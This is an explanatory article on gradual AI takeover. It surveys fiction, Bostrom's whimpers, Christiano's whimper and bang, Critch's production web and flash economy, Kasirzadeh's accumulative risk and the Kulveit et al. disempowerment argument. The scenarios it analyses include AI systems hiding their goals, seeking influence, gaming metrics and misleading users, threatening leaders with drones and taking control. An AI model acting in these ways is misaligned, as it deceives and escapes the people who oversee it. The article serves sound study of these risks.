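# Gradual AI takeover: scenarios in which people and institutions adapt to AI and lose control without being overthrown

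## What a gradual AI takeover is

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, determine what happens to a society, and people cannot reverse this. Most accounts describe a sudden takeover, in which AI systems plan and carry out a decisive act such as a coup or an attack. A gradual takeover has the same outcome without such an act. People hand tasks and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for good reasons, and adapt their work, laws and expectations to the results, until they can no longer direct the society they live in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its most common name. Researchers disagree about how likely a gradual takeover is and whether every version of it would be bad.

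### A town over fifteen years

An invented example shows how the steps might fit together. The council of a town of 40,000 people buys an AI system to answer questions about housing benefit. Waiting times fall from six weeks to two days. In the third year the system starts drafting the benefit decisions, which officers check and sign, and an audit finds fewer mistakes than before. In the fifth year the council uses the system to forecast the budget, and when two finance officers retire, it spends their salaries on the library instead of replacing them.

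By the seventh year most other towns have done the same, and the national government redesigns its grants to match. Towns must now report their spending and road conditions every hour, which no team of clerks could manage. The council's insurer offers a large discount to towns that follow the system's maintenance schedule. In the tenth year the council rewrites its by-laws so the system can apply them directly. By then residents' own AI assistants settle parking disputes and planning objections with the town's system in seconds, and the council stops holding its monthly public meeting because nobody comes.

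In the thirteenth year a new majority wins the election on a promise to return planning and budgeting to people. The councillors intend to keep the promise, but they find that nobody on the staff has ever drawn up a budget and the by-laws no longer make sense to a human reader. Leaving the system would end the grants and the insurance, and rebuilding the old offices would take four years, during which benefits would go unpaid. In the fifteenth year they vote to renew the contract.

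Nobody lied to this town, and the system always did what the council asked. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario paper looking ahead to about 2049, describes a similar situation at the national level, where elections still take place and representatives "ratify algorithmic recommendations". *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy. The first firms and politicians to adopt AI benefit from it, so their competitors follow.

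The town's case alone is not a takeover, because the national government could waive the reporting rules, and a neighbouring town could lend it a finance officer. It would become part of a takeover only if the government, the insurer and the neighbours were all in the same position, leaving nobody outside to help. The example also assumes that the council kept no manual fallback, that no rival supplier offered a way out, and that voters waited thirteen years to object. Much of the dispute over gradual takeover is about how safe large assumptions like these are.

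### The main terms

*Delegation* means letting an AI system handle a task or decision that a person used to handle. *Dependence* means that withdrawing AI would do more harm than a person or institution can bear. Delegation can lead to dependence, as it did in the town, but dependence is still some way short of losing control. A hospital depends on electricity, for example, but its doctors still decide whom to treat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, describes a path through gradual delegation but also cautions that dependence need not lead to disempowerment.

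"Control" is harder to define for a whole society than for a company, which has a board and stated aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has neither, and that its goals emerge from billions of people acting through culture, markets and institutions. The paper describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future, which it can lose through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. If that is right, there may be no particular office that lost control and no date when it happened.

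*Disempowerment* is the loss of that influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or improve their living standards while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Someone whose wealth doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold holds a fiftieth of their former share. The people of the town are disempowered in the relative sense at most, since their benefits arrive on time and their roads are good. Showing that AI will reduce people's share of influence is therefore not enough to show that they will end up poor or in danger. That requires a separate argument that relative disempowerment will lead to absolute disempowerment.

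A claim that people would lose control permanently also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence) and separately estimates the probability that a loss would be permanent. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A society could therefore score low one year and recover later. Its parliament and courts could also keep their full legal authority after losing their effective influence. The score is partly subjective, because whoever assigns it must first decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. It also doesn't show how the remaining influence is distributed among people.

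*Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. Writers on AI safety mostly apply the word to AI systems. An aligned assistant does what its developers and users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to institutions. They call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it rewards and produces outcomes that satisfy human preferences. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, partly because people vote and buy things and partly because institutions need people's work. Much of their argument depends on the second reason.

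The wider use of the word matters because one kind of alignment can exist without the other. The town's AI system was aligned by any ordinary test. It followed instructions, made fewer mistakes than the officers and hid nothing. Yet residents could no longer use the council to change how their town was run. This is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome. Most research on sudden takeover is about how to align individual systems, so if they are right, solving that problem completely would still leave gradual takeover unsolved.

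*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call it slow or fast depending on how quickly AI improves. Takeover, which is easily confused with takeoff, concerns who ends up making decisions. A slow takeoff could still end with AI systems staging a coup, and a fast one might leave people little time to delegate and adapt, which a gradual takeover requires.

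The last term is *existential catastrophe*. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe. The second half of the definition can apply to futures where everyone survives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction, and would be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't. 80,000 Hours is less sure. One of the doubts it lists about the problem is that a future under AI control might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

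### Adaptation in both directions

People first adapt AI to themselves. Developers train systems on human ratings, watch what customers use and drop what customers dislike. A system succeeds if it gives people what they already wanted.

Then people start adapting to AI. In the town, the government changed its grant forms, the council rewrote its by-laws and the residents gave up their meetings. They made these changes on their own initiative, because once an AI system is doing the work, arrangements that suit it are cheaper to run. People have adapted to other technologies in the same way. For example, they built suburbs around the car and then needed cars to live in them. But unlike cars, AI systems can also draft budgets and advise voters. If they did, people would be judging how they had adapted to AI using forecasts and advice from AI.

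Mistakes are easier to correct while people are fitting AI to their needs, because they complain about a bad system and somebody fixes it or buys another. Once their needs have begun to shift, complaints are a weaker guide. Residents who have never spoken to an official will not report in a survey that they miss it. High satisfaction in the survey could therefore mean either that the system serves people well or that they have come to want what it provides. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts such a change in what people want among the extreme possibilities, in which the loss of control would erode people's capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them.

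The adaptation could begin well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If the output of these teams reflects values that differ systematically from those of people working without AI, and the teams win anyway because they are faster or more capable, then economically and culturally important work would drift away from what people value, even while people still held every job. Both assumptions could be false, but the argument shows that the number of jobs people hold is a poor measure of their influence.

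### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its advanced machines after being persuaded by a treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which takes up several chapters. The chapters grew out of newspaper articles, among them "Darwin among the Machines", which Butler rewrote and enlarged in 1865. "The Book of the Machines" predicts a gradual takeover rather than a revolt, in which the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It argues that people already feed, repair and improve their machines, and would soon die without them. It also argues that people adapt to machines, and calls the human soul "a machine-made thing" because machines have shaped how people think and feel. Butler's point is that machines need no intentions to gain control, as long as people keep finding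 it worthwhile to serve them.

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) depicts the end state of a gradual takeover. People live underground in identical rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Beds come in a single size because offering another would require vast changes to the Machine. The authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow up strong, on the ground that they would be unhappy in such a life, and the narrator asks drily, "Man must be adapted to his surroundings, must he not?" Kuno, a rebel, says that people built the Machine to do their will but "we cannot make it do our will now". The Central Committee announces each new development but does not cause it, and no living person understands the Machine as a whole.

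In Forster's story, people adapt even to the Machine's faults. When it begins to fail, the recorded music develops a gasping sigh. Kuno's mother complains to a committee, but eventually hears the sigh as part of the melody. People also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. They protest in earnest only when their beds stop appearing, "for mankind was not yet sufficiently adaptable to do without sleeping". The Machine finally breaks down and kills the people who can no longer repair it, whereas in most modern AI scenarios the systems go on working very well.

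The idea had appeared in fiction before Bostrom analysed it in a 2002 paper. He sorted existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but never develops further), shrieks (a narrow and undesirable form of advanced civilisation) and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have all but disappeared. Bostrom classed badly programmed superintelligence under bangs and shrieks, whereas competition drives his main whimper scenario. Machine intelligences and uploads (human minds copied into computers) can reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them works fast, and those that spend resources on anything unproductive, which Bostrom calls hobbies, lose ground to those that do not. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would still own a shrinking share of a growing total.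 Otherwise they would die out. A society could tax non-hobbyists to offset their advantage, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government.

He set this in a posthuman future, perhaps a distant one, though he warned that near-term choices might determine its course. He also thought people would underrate such risks because films and novels make dramatic disasters feel realistic, and that a careful forecaster should therefore give more credence to boring ones. That correction is fair, but it favours dull scenarios in general and doesn't support any particular one. The town example above is also a story, and each step added to make it easier to follow makes the whole less probable.

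Scenarios written specifically about AI set the process earlier, among ordinary firms, voters and governments. They include Scott Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" (2016), Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "TASRA" (2023) and Dan Hendrycks's "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Those from 2025 include *Gradual Disempowerment*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "The Intelligence Curse", Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating AI risks and Krook's of a slow decline in human autonomy. By October 2026 the subject had reached general news, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

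In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two of these accounts together, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, for showing a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". This objection applies less to the older fiction. Butler's Erewhonians fought a civil war over their machines, and the side that wanted to destroy them won. In Forster's story, there had once been a Great Rebellion, and the rebels' bones still lay around the exits to the surface.

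## How gradual takeovers differ from coups and sudden takeovers

In the best-known story of AI takeover, a single system becomes far more capable than people within days or months, hides its intentions, and then seizes power by force. Takeover scenarios can vary in six ways: how fast AI improves, whether anything intends to take control, who has control at the end, whether anyone uses force, what people can see while it happens, and when it becomes too late to stop. A gradual takeover can be the opposite of the best-known story in all six, with slow progress, no intent, no violence and no clear moment of loss. The scenarios that researchers have worked out in detail mix features of both. Some develop over many years but end within days, and in one of them AI transforms the world in about two years although no system sets out to rule it.

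### The ascended economy

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each replacement raises profits. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company went the same way, the economy could go on building mines, railways and factories without serving anyone.

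Nobody in this story wants to take power, and Alexander saw an obvious problem with it. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on. Every chain of demand should therefore lead back to a human customer, and every chain of ownership to a human shareholder. A loop that left people out, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company trading only with each other, could form only by accident. Alexander suggested this could happen through drift. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a consumer, and each served the next slightly wrongly, the mine could end up doing something no consumer wanted. As a hint of such drift, Alexander mentioned plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. This is weak evidence for an economy without people,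 since people would still collect the profits.

Alexander expected the first few years to go reasonably well, especially if citizens received shares in the automated companies. The danger would come once the companies were smarter than their regulators. A company told to maximise shareholder value and obey local law would look for gaps in the law, and a sufficiently intelligent one would always find them. But Alexander doubted this would happen, because a laboratory would probably develop a superintelligence before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

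### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) tells two stories about what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what they want. He calls the endings a whimper and a bang.

The gradual scenario, or "whimper," arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error works well when results are quick and easy to measure. A political campaign can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that win votes, but it can't use the same method to help a voter work out whether the candidate would be good for the country. Similarly, police can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, which widens the gap between people's ability to achieve what they can measure and their ability to achieve what they want.

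In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice the gap between what is measured and what they want, and they fix it with better measures and rules against manipulation. As the systems grow more complex, this work becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to AI, which also needs a measure of success. Eventually police software keeps complaints down by hiding failures, and investment advisers merely convince clients that their money is changing the world. Many voters sense that something is wrong, but their demands for reform are badly aimed, and countries that slow down fall behind. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going badly, because for some time everyone really is getting richer. Christiano thinks people may never agree that they have lost control.

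The "bang" in Christiano's account comes from systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and few goals match what the developers intended. They could also be rare, because training changes systems a little at a time, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they were sophisticated enough to fake them. Testing is an unreliable remedy, since giving more power to systems that seem harmless rewards them for seeming harmless.

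Such systems would be useful for years. A few would misbehave early, like an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would deal with them. If people handled every small failure well, they might never have a medium-sized one that alarmed them into doing more. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack would strike when society could no longer manage without automation. Some systems would stop cooperating, which would worsen the crisis and lead more systems to do the same. Afterwards, people would be left with powerful systems they couldn't remove. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and their attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems.

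Many readers took the essay to mean that AI would take over without violence. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that AI systems in these scenarios would end up controlling every army that mattered, and that the essay's wording obscured this. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the whimper, perhaps about a year later, and said his account of the whimper was misleading in that sense. He had focused on the period before the takeover because that was the last chance to prevent the outcome. Shulman doubted that a society that had partly lost control could last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and undo the manipulation, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose everything else. If Shulman is right, the gradual decline that makes the whimper distinctive would be short and would end in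 either recovery or total loss.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) develops Alexander's idea step by step. Technology companies sell software to help managers, and it turns out to be able to do nearly all of their work. Fully automated firms can negotiate and deliver faster than firms that keep human staff, and they prefer to trade with other fast firms. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. The web sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to challenge in court because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The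 companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the version with better regulators, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The story still ends the same way, which Critch compares to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though people swap places at the front and someone who wanders off has to hurry back. If competition drives automation in the same way, shutting down one company or aligning one AI system would not change the overall direction.

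Competition for speed explains why people leave the companies, but it doesn't explain why the companies stop serving people. A company aligned with its owners could automate just as completely, trade just as fast and pay the owners the profits. Whether the companies in the story serve people depends on their objectives, which developers tuned to reproduce productive business practices and which nobody can read. Critch recommends working on both problems, by giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity and by reducing the competitive pressure between firms.

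*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the production web to illustrate harms for which no single group is accountable. Its real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the crash, but they might not be able to reverse the effects of a production web. Critch and Russell describe its change from helpful to harmful as too gradual to provoke collective action in time. In their best ending, people shut the web down and suffer decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. In the worst, people fight the automated companies or die before organising a defence.

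The web can also form quickly. In what Critch calls a flash economy, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and within 60 days dozens of automated organisations use it to make deals. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, and publish news that makes people like them. Early in the second year they persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders, and soon they are covering the Earth's surface with factories. Each organisation pursues production and trade in its own industry, and uses gifts and threats for that purpose, without planning to end human control.

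### Collapse with nobody in control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

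Kasirzadeh's example of accumulation is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Fake media and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power networks. Citizens expect constant surveillance and censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, riots break out, and a public that trusts no source of information can't cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

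Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm builds up slowly, as a gradual takeover does, but it ends in a collapse that leaves nobody in control, so it isn't a takeover by AI or by anyone else. It also results from things that go wrong, such as fraud, surveillance and unemployment, whereas a gradual takeover results largely from things that work. A government that tracked accidents and abuses could therefore notice the perfect storm developing and still miss the production web, which for years would appear in its statistics as cheap goods.

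### Sorting the scenarios

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven of these stories by three variables: whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong. In a failure of *outer alignment*, developers train a system towards the wrong target, such as fewer reported crimes. In a failure of *inner alignment*, training produces a system with some other goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The whimper and the production web are outer failures, and the bang is an inner one.

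Clarke and Martin found that the outcome of an outer failure depends a good deal on how crude the target is. They imagine each system seeing the world only through human ratings and statistics, and trying to make those look good. In the whimper these measures cover much of the world, so the systems have to keep much of it in good order, and Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems would leave some people alone at around 50%. In the production web the measures cover little except output. They would not get worse if the water ran out, and extinction is the only likely result. People also lose control sooner, since the companies need only be strong enough to resist them and don't have to keep them content.

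Crude targets also cause more accidents early on, when people could still respond, which makes these stories harder to believe. Explaining why people keep deploying such systems anyway requires assuming stronger competition between firms or countries. This is a useful check on any gradual scenario, because the more visible the harms are, the more pressure is needed to keep people deploying AI.

Clarke and Martin also cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how it had most likely come about. On average, the researchers assigned 18% to the whimper, 16% to the bang, 16% to a superintelligence taking over, 26% to war and misuse without an AI takeover, and 25% to other possibilities. These are opinions from 2021 or earlier, but they show that specialists did not then treat any one story as the standard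 case.

Their collection also includes a *soft takeoff* scenario, which they credit to Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI improves much faster than it did in 2021 but without a sudden jump, and many companies use it. One system then obtains more computing power, improves itself faster than its rivals and gets far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. The table compares this scenario with the others.

| Scenario | AI progress | Intent to take control | In control at the end | Force | What people see | Point of no return |
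|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone superintelligence | Sudden jump | Yes | One AI system | Likely | Little until the end | When it far outstrips people |
| Soft takeoff | Fast, no jump | Yes | One AI system | Likely | One system pulling ahead | When no rival can catch up |
| Ascended economy | No jump | No | Automated companies | Not needed | Economic growth | Unclear |
| Whimper | No jump | No | Many AI systems | Later, if at all | Prosperity, vague unease | No single point |
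| Bang | No jump | Yes, hidden | Surviving AI systems | Likely | Small failures | A crisis too large to recover from |
| Production web | No jump | No | Automated companies | If people resist | Cheap goods | When survival depends on the web |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump | No | Automated organisations | Threats | Free food and houses | During the second year |
| Perfect storm | No jump | Not by AI | Nobody | Riots and wars | Many separate harms | After the blackouts |

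Whether a takeover is intended is only loosely connected to whether it involves force. The production web involves no plan to seize control, but it could end in a war that people start by trying to switch it off. In the bloodless version of the bang, AI systems that want control get it without force.

The entries for the point of no return are the least certain, because most authors describe it vaguely. Some writers doubt that a slow decline is the same kind of catastrophe as a sudden one, because it has no clear moment. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". But the last year in which people could feasibly reverse a decline can pass without anyone noticing.

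### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system runs a country's ports, hospitals and air defences faultlessly for ten years and then overthrows the government. Until the overthrow, this would look like part of a gradual takeover. Whether it was one depends on whether people could have replaced the system the day before. If they could have, they still had control, and the overthrow was a sudden takeover with a long preparation. If they couldn't, they had already lost control before the overthrow. Finding the system's hidden goals would have prevented the sudden takeover, but it wouldn't prevent a gradual one, because people can become too dependent on even an honest system to replace it.

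The system might also have encouraged that dependence on purpose by making itself useful in more and more places. Such a takeover would be planned but still gradual, as long as it never needed a decisive act. The absence of a seizure of power is therefore a better test of a gradual takeover than the absence of intent, which outsiders may be unable to check.

A legislature could also vote control away. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which politicians promise, more or less openly, to follow their AI systems' advice, and voters like the results. Some countries later grant robots legal rights and let AI systems stand for office. Robots soon outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. When the robots find solar panels more profitable than farms, people protest but lack the votes and money to change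 anything. A few turn to violence and are killed, and most of the rest starve. Critch and Tsimerman class this as unintentional because nobody set out to kill humanity.

Every important step in that story is public and lawful, so a takeover does not have to be secret or a coup. The story also shows why delegating decisions to AI is not enough for a takeover. As long as only people can vote, they can elect politicians who ignore the AI's advice or repeal the law that gave AI its powers. Once most voters are robots, people can't repeal that law without the robots' consent. Giving robots the vote is therefore closer to the point of no return than following the advice was, although people might have come to depend on the advice long before.

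Rule by a small group of people through AI is power concentration rather than AI takeover, because people still decide what happens. This is true whether the group came to power in an AI-enabled coup or by buying up companies, and even if most of the population is as powerless as in an AI takeover. But the group can lose control over time, because its orders and the reports on their results both pass through AI systems. This puts the rulers in the position of Christiano's investors, whose advisers only convince them that they are having an effect. If the rulers can no longer get what they want when the systems would have chosen something else, they have lost control too, and the situation has become a gradual AI takeover.

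People might also lose control in some countries but not in others. Shulman suggested a future in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while people still control Japan's AI systems. Whether humanity as a whole had lost control would then depend on how much influence Japan still had and whether it could defend itself.

### Why slow takeoff is not the same as gradual takeover

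A slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover, as in both the soft takeoff and the bang. AI spreads through the economy for years without a sudden jump in ability, and then a decisive break ends human control. People may have delegated a great deal to AI by then, but the delegation only puts the systems in a position to make that break. If slow progress ends with a group of generals using AI to seize the government, that is a coup rather than an AI takeover.

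The reverse is also possible. In the flash economy, AI improves extremely quickly, but people lose control through a series of attractive deals, and the threats come after most of the deals are done. Those threats make it a borderline case. Without the drones, it would be a gradual takeover that took about two years, since the definition sets no minimum length.

*Tales of Takeover in CCF World* starts from Tom Davidson's forecast, which lies between these cases. In it, AI improves continuously but fast, and people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. At the same speed of progress, delegating that much could lead to a gradual takeover or give the assistants the means to carry out a sudden one.

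Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar story of a sudden takeover, because companies and governments would have less time to put AI to work widely. Much the same failures could then happen inside a single AI laboratory. Critch put less weight on speed and asked readers to focus on the competitive process, which could run at the pace of human managers or of machines. The two views are compatible because Christiano was addressing how widely society would be using AI when control was lost, while Critch was addressing what would displace people.

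## Why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need

The production web explained why firms might stop employing people, but not why they would stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason, which they also apply to states and cultures. Governments and companies have always needed things from ordinary people, such as work, taxes, military service and everyday cooperation, and have had to treat people well enough to get them. If AI supplied those things more cheaply, governments and companies could treat people worse and lose little by it, even if nobody in charge became crueller.

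### The six claims

The argument dates from January 2025. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It rests on six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as governments and economies, broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them doing it: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
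3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems fail badly enough, especially together, people will probably end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to feed or protect themselves.

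Few people would dispute the first claim, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the whole argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds it generous to today's institutions. Mowshowitz writes that they often serve people badly, and that societies survive this because they have so much surplus to waste.

The argument depends mostly on claim 3, which contains two predictions. A government that needs people less has, almost by definition, less reason of its own to look after them. It is much less obvious that votes would also lose their force, since a retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If votes alone were enough to control a government, people could stop working and still control it. Claim 6 also makes a large step, from relative to absolute disempowerment.

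Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act on their own instead of under an owner's direct control, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. In his view, the economist Tyler Cowen had responded to the paper as if every AI system would have an owner in charge of it. Without the seventh claim, the other six could all be true in a world where a few people own the AI systems and everyone else is powerless, which would be a concentration of power rather than an AI takeover.

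### Two kinds of alignment

*Explicit alignment* comes from what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, suing, boycotting a company or going on strike. *Implicit alignment* comes from the institution's own need for people. A government that wants a productive economy and a capable army has a reason to build schools even if nobody votes for them. The two overlap in a strike, which is deliberate but works only because the employer loses money while the work stops.

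Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. The claim is hard to test because no state has ever run without human workers, soldiers and officials. The evidence has to come from history and from states that needed their people somewhat less than others did.

The historical argument is that rulers granted rights when they needed something in return. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and finds three such needs. Rulers wanted mass armies, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe date from around the time of major wars. They wanted higher taxes to pay for those wars, and taxpayers asked for the vote in exchange. Industrial economies also needed educated workers, although von Knebel notes that the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and that any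 single factory owner would have gained little from it.

The review mainly covers transitions that rulers started or helped along and leaves out revolutions, so it is more likely to find that democracy grew out of rulers' calculations. Von Knebel doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main cause, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Yet the review reports that historians have explained reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt to prevent unrest. Mowshowitz thinks the ability to rebel is a large part of what restrains governments.

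Democracy may also last for reasons other than those that brought it about. Von Knebel cites an estimate that countries' income per person rises by about 20% after they become democratic, and suggests that open debate helps governments avoid bad decisions, including bad wars. AI could erode these advantages if it gave autocrats better information than their frightened subordinates do now.

### How a state could come to need its citizens less

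Taxes are the simplest case. Most governments depend largely on taxing what their citizens earn, so they gain revenue when citizens become healthier and more skilled. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue, governments would get a better return from investing in power stations than in primary schools.

A government that relies on soldiers and police risks a mutiny if it badly mistreats the part of the population they come from, and individuals can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines have no family ties to the population, and they refuse orders only if somebody has designed them to. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. Surveillance once took large numbers of informants and analysts, but by 2019, according to a Carnegie index that the post cites, at least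 75 of 176 countries were using AI for it. The number of people needed will not soon reach zero, because drones and robots still require supplies and maintenance, but a few thousand technicians are easier to pay off than an army of conscripts.

Civil servants apply rules with some judgement. An official may accept a late form from someone who has just left hospital, or quietly fail to enforce a law that everybody hates. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers could prefer AI officials because they would not take bribes, build up power of their own or object on principle. Citizens would welcome some of this. Human discretion has also let officials favour their friends and turn away people they disliked, so removing it would protect some people from unfair treatment but would also end the leniency that helps others.

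National law could change as the invented town's by-laws did, until nobody could challenge a decision without an AI assistant. But most people already need a lawyer for anything complicated, and a cheap, competent AI assistant might help them defend themselves better than they can now. Much depends on whether the assistant acts for the citizen or the state.

Elections could continue through all of this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, predicted that even if the winners had promised to keep people in charge of key decisions, competition with other countries would leave them as little choice as the town's new majority had.

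### What governments have handed over so far

The best-documented recent case comes from the US House of Representatives, where staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. Specialist lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel turn ideas into legal text and correct other people's drafts. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. Four congressional staffers said that using AI for drafting was becoming routine.

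So far AI has made these lawyers more necessary, but that could change quickly, because AI-written drafts are likely to get better and the office is under strain. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost three times as many as members introduced. It has hired fast to keep up, and 58% of its lawyers now have less than ten years' service. An overworked office with many newcomers has good reason to start trusting the drafts once most of them are sound.

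Small countries have a different motive for using AI. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes it as a possible answer to a chronic shortage of legislative drafters. Michelle Daley, the new president of the Commonwealth's association of legislative counsel, said the subject had been on the agenda of at least two of its conferences. One obstacle in the Caribbean is that many laws are not readily available online for an AI system to consult.

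US federal agencies have begun to use AI to write regulations, as part of the Trump administration's effort to cut regulation. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that this will make decisions harder to explain and defend. Former officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules. Some politicians want to stop such uses of AI (NSPR, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws*, 2026).

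These cases support the prediction that governments will adopt AI because it saves effort, even when it works badly. In these cases the AI drafts and advises, and people still make the final decisions. They provide little evidence about claim 3, because none of these governments has come to need its citizens' taxes, work or obedience any less. Explicit alignment also seems to be working fairly well, since judges can strike down a regulation that an agency can't justify and legislators can propose a ban.

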